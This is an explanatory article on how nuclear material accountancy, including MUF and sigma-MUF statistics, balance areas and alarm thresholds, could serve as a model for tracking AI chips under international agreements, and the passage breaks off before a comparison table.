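# Statistical testing of nuclear inventory differences as a model for AI chip balances

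## What is a material balance, and why draw one up for AI chips?

A material balance is an accounting check on a stock of something valuable. The accountant takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is physically there at the end. Nuclear plants have drawn up these balances for decades, because a few kilograms of missing plutonium could end up in a bomb. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed keeping similar accounts of the specialised chips that companies use to train AI models.

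### Who keeps the nuclear accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check that states keep their nuclear promises. A country that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The IAEA acknowledges in its 2022 safeguards glossary that it cannot give absolute assurance, and it relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from cheating.

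The plant operator does most of the measuring. It weighs and samples the material, keeps the ledger, and periodically takes a full physical inventory. A state or regional authority collects the operator's figures, checks its work, and reports to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors then verify the records independently, and the agency decides whether measurement error could explain any discrepancy.

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, is the regional authority in the European Union. According to the European Commission's *New Euratom safeguards regulation* (2025), Euratom's founding treaty obliges the Commission to ensure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its intended use. The IAEA checks that states keep their commitments, whereas Euratom deals with companies directly. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards*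 (2025) applies to any person or undertaking that operates an installation using nuclear material, and the Commission sends its own inspectors.

### The equation, with an example

The gap between the books and the stock has a name, material unaccounted for, or MUF. Some plants call it the inventory difference. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the usual formula:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

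PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. Here is a year at an invented plant that makes plutonium fuel:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120.0 |
| Plus receipts | 400.0 |
| Minus shipments | 385.0 |
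| Minus measured waste | 1.5 |
| Book inventory | 133.5 |
| Closing stock, as measured | 132.9 |
| **MUF** | **0.6** |

A positive MUF means that the staff found less than the books led them to expect. (The Euratom regulation subtracts the other way round, so the same shortfall would appear there as −0.6 kg.)

Probably nobody has stolen the 600 grams. This is a bulk plant, one that handles loose material such as powder, liquid or gas, and every figure in the table comes from a measurement with some error in it. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, even an honest plant's balance is never exactly zero, though it would be with perfect instruments.

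Staff take inventory of numbered fuel assemblies by counting them. The US Department of Energy treats any nonzero material unaccounted for (MUF) in such a store as a sign of a problem to investigate, even if the problem is only a bookkeeping mistake. Nuclear material is classed as items rather than bulk material when each piece is individually identified. Fuel pellets are solid and countable, but the IAEA classes them as bulk material where nobody identifies them individually. AI chips carry individual numbers, so they count as items.

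A gap can have innocent causes other than measurement error. A clerk may mistype a weight, or a shipment may leave before the inventory but be entered in the ledger after it. Powder can stick to the inside of pipes and filters. Plutonium also decays. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, loses half its quantity in a little over 14 years, so an operator who forgets to record the decay will find less plutonium than the ledger shows.

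The deliberate causes of a gap are theft, usually with an insider's help, and diversion by the state itself. A competent diverter would try to leave no gap. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes overstating shipments or waste, understating receipts, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, and replacing real items with dummies. All of these make the books agree with the apparent stock. A balance with no gap is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing until someone independent has checked the entries, which is why inspectors take their own measurements. A diverter can also leave the books alone and take so little that the loss passes for measurement error.

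### Telling a loss from an error

Suppose the plant in the example could repeat the same year many times, with nothing diverted and fresh measurement errors each time. The MUF would scatter around zero. Its standard deviation, called sigma-MUF, measures that scatter. About two thirds of the results would lie within one standard deviation of zero, and about 95 percent within two. The IAEA expects a sigma-MUF of about 0.5 percent for plants that fabricate plutonium fuel. For the 400 kg that came in, that is 2 kg, so a MUF of 0.6 kg is unremarkable.

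An inspector still has to decide when to raise an alarm. Say the line is at 3.3 kg. With a standard deviation of 2 kg, an honest plant would cross it about one year in twenty, and that 5 percent is the false-alarm probability. If somebody had taken 8 kg, the results would scatter around 8 instead of zero, and about 99 percent of them would cross the line. This is the detection probability for a loss of 8 kg. For a loss of 2 kg it is only about one in four. The inspector can improve those odds by lowering the line, at the price of accusing more honest operators. (All these figures are illustrative and assume a bell-shaped distribution of errors.)

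Eight kilograms is the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, the approximate amount with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This amount allows for losses during manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235.

Inspectors also need to detect a loss quickly. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything prepared would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb components, or one to three months if it started from spent fuel. The timeliness goal, which is the target for how soon inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing, largely determines how often they visit. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives typical intervals of one, three or twelve months depending on the material, and a standard of a 90 percent chance of detecting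 diversions of the most sensitive material from declared plants.

### The life of an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. These operations make up most of the work of training and running AI models. Analysts usually compare accelerators with Nvidia's H100, and often count other chips in H100-equivalents.

An AI chip is made at a fabrication plant, or fab, where lithography machines print many copies of the processor onto a silicon wafer. Very few firms can do this. According to If Anyone Builds It's *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the fabs need. Some of the copies on each wafer are defective, so the number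 of wafers alone does not determine the number of working chips.

A packaging plant then cuts up the wafer and mounts the good processors next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come from two or three suppliers. Accelerators can be counted only after this step, when they are finished. Server manufacturers, often in another country, fit the accelerators onto boards, commonly eight to a server, and ship complete machines or racks to a data centre. The operator installs them, removes the ones that fail, returns some to the maker and perhaps sells the older ones second-hand. Finally, a recycler destroys them and reports doing so. Baker treats a false report of destruction as a separate diversion route, and suggests inspecting the destruction or making owners store old chips until they are obsolete.

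At any point on this path the nuclear equation works with chips in place of kilograms. A data centre that opened the quarter with 10,000 accelerators, received 2,000, returned 300 and scrapped 50 should hold 11,650. If inspectors find 11,646, four are missing. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

### Why an agreement would need the count

The most demanding proposal so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to prohibit any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and to monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

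A rule like that depends on knowing where the chips are. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. As an illustration, at an assumed 40 percent of that rate, a thousand H100s would pass the prohibited level in about a month, while sixteen would take about five years. Scher and colleagues therefore want the coalition to locate the existing chips and track every new one, using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, power monitoring and whistleblowers.

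Other proposals focus on what the chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), whose first author is also Baker, describes "compute accounting", in which a verifier estimates how much AI computing a party did in total, then checks how much of it the declared jobs explain. If they explain nearly all of it, too little is left for a large secret training run. This is also a balance, with computation as its unit, but computation is very hard to measure because a chip's rate of useful work can be anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of its maximum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that a developer may declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

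Compute accounting also covers only the clusters that the verifier knows about. If a data centre's chips are not on the list, the account of chip use will leave them out too, so the chip count has to come first.

A complete chip balance would require the two leading powers, the United States and China, to accept a kind of accounting that neither has ever accepted for all its nuclear material. Both are nuclear-weapon states, and NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's findings for such states cover only selected facilities.

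### Who has drawn the parallel, and how far they took it

*OHGOOD*, a later proposal for a body to coordinate compute governance, traces the idea to two pieces of work from about the same time. Shavit designed a scheme for checking large training runs and saw that it would need a directory of chip owners. Baker wrote a case study of nuclear verification, with an appendix on how inspectors might verify "AI chip accounts".

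That appendix is still the most detailed treatment of the inspection side. States would tell an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and would declare the machines that make them. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see the chips. Data centres would have to hold chips for a minimum time, so that an operator could not always claim that a requested chip had just left. Baker presents the scheme as proof that verification is feasible and explicitly does not recommend it. The aim is to detect "many" hidden chips, but Baker does not say how many. Baker adds in a footnote that each check needs a tighter limit than the scheme as a whole, because the errors tolerated in each check add up.

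Baker also found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. The known failures involved secret facilities, above all in Iraq before the early 1990s. This is encouraging about accountancy, but activity outside the accounts remains a worry. For chips, the equivalent dangers are a hidden fab and a stockpile that predates the agreement. A hidden fab looks hard to build, because so few firms can make these chips. An earlier stockpile is a real problem, because a balance needs an opening stock and the world has been buying accelerators for years without establishing one.

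Two proposals from 2025 include parts of a material balance for chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is mainly about building enforcement into new chips, but it also calls for a "census" of old ones, based on makers' records. It predicts that the computing power left unaccounted for could fall to a level comparable with other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. This comes close to defining a tolerable level of material unaccounted for (MUF), though the paper gives no figure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have manufacturers report production and destinations to a global registry, which inspectors would compare with fab logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. These records would supply the receipts and shipments for a balance, with evidence from both suppliers and buyers.

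Two papers from 2026 explicitly use nuclear accounting as a model. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) reviews 24 IAEA tools and adapts the physical inventory listing, the itemised closing stock that an operator reports, into a "Hardware Inventory Report" for data centres. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand one. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) calls a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction "analogous to nuclear material accountancy" and rates it as achievable in the near term. These ratings are compatible because Ansari is judging whether the engineering is feasible, while Krawec is mostly judging the politics.

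According to *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, the analogy between nuclear and chip accounting rests on the belief that a single scarce resource, fissile material in one case and chips in the other, accounts for most of the danger. More efficient algorithms would weaken that belief, because fewer chips would then do the same harm. Baker also notes that enrichment plants scatter particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, whereas AI chips leave no obvious equivalent. An inspector who distrusts a chip account therefore has one fewer independent way to test it.

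As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a chip balance, whether from real records or a simulation. The proposals go no further than registries, inventories and inspections. Nuclear planners, by contrast, can use MAPIT, software documented by Sandia National Laboratories, to simulate the same plant many times with different random measurement errors and see how often a given test would detect a loss.

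## Where are the boundaries of a balance drawn, and where would they lie for chips?

The invented fuel plant in the last section had one opening stock and one closing stock. Real plants are often too large or too varied for a single balance, so inspectors divide them into material balance areas (MBAs) and close a separate balance for each.

The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model text for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires that staff be able to determine the quantity in every transfer into or out of such an area and take a physical inventory of whatever is inside. They do both at key measurement points (KMPs), where the material is in a form that they can measure. Flow KMPs, such as a loading dock with a scale, are for material crossing the boundary, and inventory KMPs, such as a storeroom, are for material at rest. The IAEA states a MUF for each area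 and each period. Inspectors can use the accounts to trace a gap in a balance to an area, but no further.

### A fuel plant in three parts

An IAEA booklet (1985) describes the areas of a medium-sized plant that makes uranium fuel for power reactors. Uranium arrives in large cylinders as solid uranium hexafluoride. The plant converts it to an oxide powder, presses the powder into pellets, bakes and grinds them, and loads them into metal tubes. It then seals the ends of the tubes to make fuel rods, which workers build into fuel assemblies.

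The plant has a feed area, a process area and a product area. In the feed area the uranium is still in its cylinders, which staff can weigh and identify one by one. The process area holds all loose material, including powder, pellets, solutions, scrap and laboratory samples. The product area holds rods and assemblies. There are flow key measurement points (KMPs) where uranium leaves the feed area, where workers load the rods and where finished assemblies leave the plant. Another covers rejected material that goes back from the product area for reprocessing. The IAEA marks rod loading as the "starting point of item accountancy", after which staff count rods and assemblies instead of measuring uranium.

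This layout confines most of the measurement error to the process area. A badly calibrated scale can't explain a rod missing from the product area.

In the model agreement, the IAEA gives four criteria for drawing the boundaries:

- The size of an area should depend on how accurately staff can close its balance. Errors grow with the amount of material, so in a very large area a serious loss could pass for error.
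- Boundaries should take advantage of walls, seals and cameras, which help to show that nothing crossed except at a KMP.
- The agency may combine several areas, or even separate sites, if it can still verify the result. Some large fuel plants are a single area.
- A state may ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors can then account for what enters and leaves that step as a unit.

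A boundary works badly if material crosses it unmeasured. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a case at a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, that dissolved spent fuel to recover plutonium. Specks of undissolved fuel floated in the solution, but the operator filtered its samples before analysing them, so nobody measured the plutonium in the specks. Inspectors thought this helped explain why the first area recorded less plutonium than the reactors had declared. The specks then passed into the second area and ended up in the waste, adding to that area's MUF as well.

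### The three reports

A state sends the IAEA three documents on each area. One, the inventory change report, lists every batch that entered or left, with its identity, the date, and the areas it came from and went to. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month. Another, the physical inventory listing, records every batch that staff found when they took stock. Taking stock at a fuel plant means stopping production for a few days, cleaning out the equipment and tagging everything.

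The third document, the material balance report, brings the other two together by setting out the whole balance from the opening stock to the MUF. An extra line adjusts the book inventory for differences between senders' and receivers' figures. The state sends the report with the listing within 30 days of the stocktaking. The IAEA keeps a parallel set of accounts and compares them with the plant's records.

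The data centre in the last section could use the same forms. Its inventory change reports would record the accelerators that arrived or went back to the maker or to a recycler. Its listing would give the serial number of every accelerator in the building, and its material balance report would show the four missing ones as the MUF.

### Where a chip account turns from bulk to item

Under the IAEA's model agreement, full safeguards begin after mining, when uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment. For chips, the obvious equivalent of ore is a blank silicon wafer, which has many uses besides AI. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring one step later, when a fab makes the processors and the high-bandwidth memory, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly.

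Each copy of the processor on a wafer is a die. Dies can be counted individually, but an account of usable ones depends on the yield, the share that work. Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large dies on each. At a yield of 70 percent it has 420,000 good dies, and at 65 percent it has 390,000. If it achieved the higher yield but reported the lower one, its account would omit 30,000 good dies.

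Counting all 600,000 dies would not expose this, because the total would be right. Inspectors would have to retest some of the supposed scrap or watch the fab destroy it. They would also need an agreed definition of a defective die, since chip makers often switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest as a working product.

After packaging, each accelerator can carry a serial number, and the account no longer needs an estimated yield. Final testing at the packaging plant therefore corresponds to rod loading at the fuel plant. The item account could begin earlier if fabs identified each die by its wafer number and position on the wafer, but they would have to keep that record when they cut the wafer.

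### A possible set of zones

No published proposal divides the whole life of a chip into balance areas, so the table gives an illustrative design with seven. A module here is a packaged chip on its own small circuit board, ready to go into a server.

| Zone | Unit of account | Counting point | Who holds the record | What can go wrong at the handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fab | Wafer, with a tally of good and bad dies | Electrical test of the finished wafer | Chip manufacturer | Good dies leave as scrap |
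| Packaging | Die on entry, packaged chip on exit | Final test, where the chip gets its serial number | Packaging firm | Working chips leave as test failures |
| Board and server assembly | Packaged chip, then module, then server | Scan on arrival, and again as each module goes into a server | Server manufacturer | A server leaves with fewer modules than its papers show |
| Distributor | Boxed module or sealed server | Warehouse door, in and out | Distributor | Goods go to a buyer who is not on the papers |
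| Data centre | Module, listed under its server | Loading dock, and the racks at stocktaking | Operator | Staff book in a server without checking the modules inside |
| Repair and returns | Module | Returns desk | Chip maker or its contractor | A replacement goes out under the old serial number |
| Destruction | Module or bare chip | Entrance to the shredder | Recycler, with an inspector present | A dummy goes in and a working chip gets the certificate |

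The zones are defined by who has custody of the chips, regardless of who owns them. Nvidia may own a chip through the first few stages without ever handling it, so it would not need a zone. Its sales records would still be a useful check on everyone else's.

Packaging is the hardest zone to balance because the unit of account changes inside it. Nvidia's B200, for example, has two dies in one package. Suppose 100,000 dies arrive, 47,000 finished chips leave and 5,000 dies are still in stock. The chips account for 94,000 dies, so another 1,000 should be among the rejects. The memory offers a second check. A B200 carries eight stacks, so those 47,000 chips should have used 376,000 of them, and the memory makers know how many they delivered. (The quantities are illustrative.)

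The records should also list each chip model separately. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a convenient unit for setting limits. But if the accounts used only that unit, an operator could remove one new chip and hide the loss by adding several old ones. Nuclear accounting has a similar unit, the effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg at 20 percent enrichment counts as 4 effective kilograms. The IAEA uses effective kilograms to limit how much inspection a plant must accept, but the plant's records still list plutonium, uranium and thorium separately by weight.

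Chips also spend time between zones, often on their way to another country. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the exporting state is responsible for nuclear material until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. Countries that the material only passes through are not responsible for it. If the same rule applied to chips, some state would always be responsible for each one. The rule would need an adjustment for Taiwan, where most AI chips are made. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

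### A few large zones or many small ones

The simplest design would treat a whole country as one zone. Companies would have to report production, imports, exports and destruction, but not sales between domestic firms. But if the balance came out 500 chips short, inspectors would know only that the chips had gone missing at some point between production and destruction. They would also have to check every site at about the same time, or an owner could show them the same chips twice. The IAEA faces a smaller version of this problem at fuel plants, where it inspects areas simultaneously in case the operator has borrowed rods from one to fill a gap in another.

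Smaller zones narrow the search but require more records. A chip that passes through the first five zones in the table changes hands four times. If sender and receiver each record every handover, a million chips produce eight million entries. Scanning serial numbers is cheap, so this is probably affordable. Independent monitoring costs far more. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, Ehinger and Johnson counted more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. They called the systems a large financial burden and found that reviewing the footage took inspectors a lot of time, even with improved software. Cameras in hundreds of data centres would likely create the same difficulty. Smaller zones also do not guarantee better detection, which depends partly on how a diverter spreads the thefts.

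Commercial secrecy is a harder problem for a fab than for most nuclear plants. A special area around a sensitive step can hide the equipment and the method, but the fab's operator also wants to hide the yield, which anyone can calculate from the number of wafers that went in and the number of good dies that came out. Merging the fab and the packaging plant into one zone would make this calculation less precise but would not conceal the yield. A better precedent may be the treatment of sensitive design documents at Rokkasho, which stay at the plant under both IAEA and state seals. Inspectors could similarly read the wafer records at the fab and take away only the number of good dies.

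A sensible compromise would put a boundary wherever custody or the unit of account changes, and make each large data centre its own zone. A cloud company with many sites would probably prefer a single zone, because it could then move servers between buildings without reporting the moves. But it could then also borrow chips from one building to make up a shortfall in another.

### What the draft agreements already provide

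The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to such a system. Within 120 days, each state would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, giving the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers "where available", and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Any facility where inspectors could not track production would have to stop making AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction, so an operator could not write chips off just by calling them faulty.

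These clauses supply most of the paperwork for a balance. The register resembles a physical inventory listing, and the notices of transfers resemble inventory change reports. But the articles on consolidating chips and monitoring production have no counterpart to the material balance report, so nobody has to add the transfers to the last register and compare the result with the next one. A clause requiring this would be easy to add, since the figures would already be there.

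The draft is stricter on transfers than nuclear practice. States normally give the IAEA two weeks' notice before preparing a nuclear export of more than one effective kilogram for shipment, and the agency is not allowed to delay the export. They report movements within the country afterwards, in their monthly reports. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and prior approval for any planned transfer of AI chips, even a domestic one. In an illustrative data centre with 100,000 accelerators, 5 percent of which need repair each year, the operator would have to file about 14 applications a day unless it could group them. Prior approval makes sense for a shipment of 1,000 chips, but a report afterwards would be enough for a single faulty module.

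*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a simpler arrangement for data centres, in which inspectors count the chips once and install cameras to make sure none leave. This relies more on containment than accounting. The paper also recommends tracking chips in preference to searching for secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will let many separate sites work as one.

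Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, two servers with eight H100s each can stay outside the monitored facilities, but a third in the same building brings all of them under the rules. The IAEA also exempts small quantities, but it limits the total for a whole state. The limit is normally one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, with uranium counted at less than its full weight, depending on its enrichment. The draft treaty sets no national limit, so a thousand owners could hold 16,000 exempt H100s between them. Scher and colleagues decided against registering every such chip because they expect few to remain outside the clusters once states have catalogued those. A balance would still need an entry for each chip that moves into or out of an exempt holding. Nuclear inventory change reports call these entries "exemption" and "de-exemption".

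## How large must a nuclear discrepancy be before it counts?

At the end of each period, every material balance area has a figure for material unaccounted for (MUF), and an inspector has to judge whether it is significant. A MUF of 5 kg would be alarming at a small plant that can measure its plutonium to within a kilogram, but at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, measurement error alone could easily produce it. The inspector therefore first has to calculate sigma-MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error would cause in the MUF if no material had been diverted.

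### The error in one measurement

Safeguards statisticians usually describe a measurement with a short equation, which Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, gives as the starting point for Sandia's simulation software:

measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

Here r is the relative random error and s is the relative systematic error. Either can be positive or negative, and small values are more common than large ones. r changes with every measurement, but s stays the same until somebody recalibrates the instrument. A poorly calibrated scale that reads 0.3 percent high on Monday will still read 0.3 percent high on Friday. Averaging ten weighings of the same drum reduces the random error but not the systematic error.

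Measuring how much plutonium is in a container usually takes several operations. The IAEA's (1982) statistical manual for its safeguards staff lists weighing the container (or measuring its volume), taking a sample, and analysing the sample. Each operation adds its own error. Sampling can add the most, because a spoonful from the top of a drum may have a higher concentration of plutonium than the rest.

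The manual also distinguishes errors from mistakes. An error is the difference between the measured value and the true one. If a clerk writes down a different number from the one on the display, that is a mistake, and the equation does not cover it. Anyone who calculates sigma-MUF assumes that the books contain no mistakes. Shoman notes that counting is the only measurement that can be completely accurate. A count of AI chips would have no r and no s, so mistakes would matter far more there.

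### From one batch to a year's balance

Suppose a plant receives n batches of M kilograms each and measures them all with the same instrument. The error in the total is:

M × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + n × M × s

The random errors partly cancel, because some are positive and others negative. The systematic error is the same in every batch, so it simply builds up. To combine independent errors, statisticians add their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations. If δr and δs are the standard deviations of r and s, then:

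variance of the total = n × M² × δr² + n² × M² × δs²

Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the same rule for errors in kilograms, which is that the random part of the variance grows with the number of batches, n, and the systematic part with n². As a percentage of the total material, the random error shrinks with the square root of n, so over 100 batches it is a tenth of what it is for one. The systematic error stays the same percentage for any number of batches.

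This is why safeguards tables list two errors for each instrument. An instrument with a random error of 0.5 percent and a systematic error of 0.3 percent has a total error of about 0.58 percent on a single batch, and so does an instrument with those two figures swapped. But over 200 batches of 40 kg, the standard deviation of the sum is about 24 kg for the first instrument and about 40 kg for the second.

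The opening and closing stocks need one more step. If staff measure both with the same instrument and do not recalibrate it in between, both figures contain the same s. The MUF includes the opening stock minus the closing stock, so most of the shared error disappears in the subtraction. Calling the stocks C₀ and C₁, Sandia National Laboratories derives the systematic variance of the difference as:

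C₀²δs² + C₁²δs² − 2C₀C₁δs² = (C₀ − C₁)²δs²

The term with the minus sign accounts for covariance, the tendency of the two errors to move together. The invented fuel plant at the start of this account opened its year with 120.0 kg and closed it with 132.9 kg. A systematic error of 0.5 percent in both measurements largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving an error of 0.5 percent of the 12.9 kg difference, or about 65 grams. Treating the two errors as independent would give 0.9 kg. Random errors do not cancel in this way, so their variances still add.

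Sigma-MUF is the square root of the sum of these variances for the input, the output and the change in stock. The input and output count as independent if the plant measures them with different instruments. If one instrument measured both, their systematic errors would largely cancel too.

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel to recover plutonium. In a year, an illustrative plant measures 200 input batches and 400 output batches, containing 40 kg and 20 kg of plutonium each, so 8,000 kg go in and 8,000 kg come out. Its stocks are negligible. The input measurements have a random error of 0.5 percent and a systematic error of 0.3 percent. The output measurements have a random error of 0.5 percent and a systematic error of 0.2 percent.

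| | Random part | Systematic part |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% of 40 kg × √200 = 2.8 kg | 0.3% of 8,000 kg = 24 kg |
| Output | 0.5% of 20 kg × √400 = 2.0 kg | 0.2% of 8,000 kg = 16 kg |

Squaring the four results, adding them and taking the square root gives a sigma-MUF of about 29 kg.

Nearly all of that uncertainty is systematic. Eliminating random error entirely would reduce sigma-MUF by only about 0.2 kg. Recalibrating every month would help much more, provided that each calibration's error was independent of the others. The systematic parts would then shrink by a factor of the square root of 12, and sigma-MUF would be about 9 kg. In practice, some of the bias would probably remain, for example if staff calibrated against the same faulty reference standard each time.

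Sandia's general formula multiplies the square of each year's total by δr² + δs², as if the plant had measured the whole year's input at once. Here that would give a sigma-MUF of 63 kg, more than twice the correct value. According to a note beside the formula, users should reduce the error terms when they make repeated measurements. This correction is essential for a plant with hundreds of batches.

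### Where the percentages come from

The current edition of the IAEA's reference figures for δr and δs, *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), covers scales, tanks, laboratory methods and radiation detectors. Each figure is the error that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve on one sample or item under normal conditions. The values are not legal limits, and a very good laboratory can achieve smaller errors.

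The table gives the values for a batch of dissolved spent fuel in a new, large plant. We can use them to check whether the errors in the worked example are realistic.

| Step | Random error (%) | Systematic error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the volume in the tank | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Measuring the density | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Taking a sample | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Analysing the plutonium by mass spectrometry | 0.2 | 0.2 |
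| **Combined** | **0.37** | **0.30** |

The last row is the square root of the summed squares. The same calculation for the output, a purified plutonium solution, gives about 0.26 and 0.19 percent. The example's systematic errors are therefore about right, and its random errors are a little too high, which hardly matters. Other materials are much harder to measure. The target for an electronic scale is 0.02 percent for each kind of error, but for sampling impure scrap from plutonium fuel, the random error alone is 10 percent.

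The IAEA derives most of the values from a database that goes back more than 30 years and holds paired measurements of the same items, one by the operator and one by an inspector. Analysts have to work out how much of the disagreement is random, how much is systematic, and whose error it is. Bonner and colleagues explain that random error makes the differences between paired measurements scatter within one inspection. If the average difference shifts from one inspection to the next, the cause is systematic error, because the parties will have recalibrated their instruments in between.

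The analysts use Grubbs' estimator to separate the inspector's random error from the operator's. A drum with more plutonium gives both parties a higher reading, so the covariance between their readings measures how much the true contents vary from drum to drum. Subtracting this covariance from the variance of the inspector's readings leaves the variance of the inspector's random error. Outside experts from laboratories, plants and national authorities then review the results. The method works only if the operator reports honestly, so inspectors need separate checks for falsified data.

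Measurement errors are often larger than theory predicts. In *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, Burr, Bonner and colleagues give the example of using gamma rays to measure the uranium-235 in drums of uranium oxide. The known sources of error add up to a predicted random error of up to about 1 percent, but the paired data show 2 to 4 percent. Inspectors have to carry their detectors to the plant, where conditions vary, and the drums may differ from those used for calibration.

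The estimates of error are themselves uncertain. Bonner and colleagues simulated five inspections with ten pairs of measurements each. Their estimate of the operator's random error was uncertain by 8 to 37 percent, depending on the shape of the error distribution, and their estimate of the systematic error was uncertain by about 50 percent. This is a problem at a large plant, where systematic error makes up almost all of sigma-MUF. If both systematic errors in the worked example were half as large as the operator thought, sigma-MUF would be 15 kg instead of 29 kg. If they were 50 percent larger, it would be 43 kg. An inspector who uses the wrong sigma will raise too many or too few alarms without knowing it.

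### The test on a single balance

A year's MUF combines the errors of hundreds of measurements. Sums of many small errors tend to follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, even when the individual errors do not, so statisticians assume the MUF is normally distributed. Its average is the true loss, L, and its standard deviation is sigma-MUF (σ).

An inspector who is looking only for losses needs a single alarm line on the positive side. At an honest plant L is zero, and a normally distributed MUF has a 5 percent chance of being more than 1.645σ above its average. Setting the line at 1.645σ therefore gives a false-alarm probability of 5 percent. If L kilograms are missing, the chance of an alarm is:

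detection probability = Φ(L/σ − 1.645)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x standard deviations. It reaches 95 percent when x is 1.645, so L/σ must be 1.645 + 1.645, or 3.29. Under this 3.29-sigma rule, an inspector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss only if the loss is at least 3.29 times sigma-MUF.

The loss has to be that large because the inspector will miss half of all losses that exactly equal the alarm line of 1.645σ, since the MUF is then as likely to fall below the line as above it. The detection probability is 26 percent for a loss of 1σ, 64 percent for 2σ, and 91 percent for 3σ.

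Inspectors can choose other values. A detection probability of 90 percent requires a loss of only 2.93σ. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) puts the usual alarm line between 2σ and 3σ. An alarm line in that range reduces the false alarm rate to between about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, but the loss must then be between 3.6σ and 4.6σ for 95 percent detection.

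The 5 percent is the chance that an honest plant sets off an alarm. It does not mean that a plant that sets one off is 95 percent likely to be guilty. Suppose that ten of 1,000 balances conceal a loss of 3.29σ. The test would raise nine or ten correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only one alarm in six would be real. (The proportion of balances that conceal a loss is invented, and the real one is probably lower.) An alarm is therefore a reason to remeasure the stock and search the records.

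The absence of an alarm rules out a loss of several σ with some confidence, but not a much smaller one.

### Why large plants miss the target

Burr, Hamada and colleagues give the example of a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and has a sigma-MUF of 0.3 percent of that, or 24 kg. They consider 0.3 percent reasonably small by the standard of the International Target Values. By the 3.29-sigma rule, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is 79 kg, almost ten times the significant quantity of 8 kg. (The paper gives 3.3 × 24 as 92 kg, which is an arithmetic slip.) If somebody took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 9 percent, compared with 5 percent if nobody had taken anything.

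Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes an older and more pessimistic estimate from a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Miller used the IAEA's standard for such plants at the time, an uncertainty of 1 percent, and assumed one full inventory a year. The smallest detectable loss was 246 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs.

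The table compares these cases with the small fuel plant and the worked example. All use the same test, with 5 percent false alarms.

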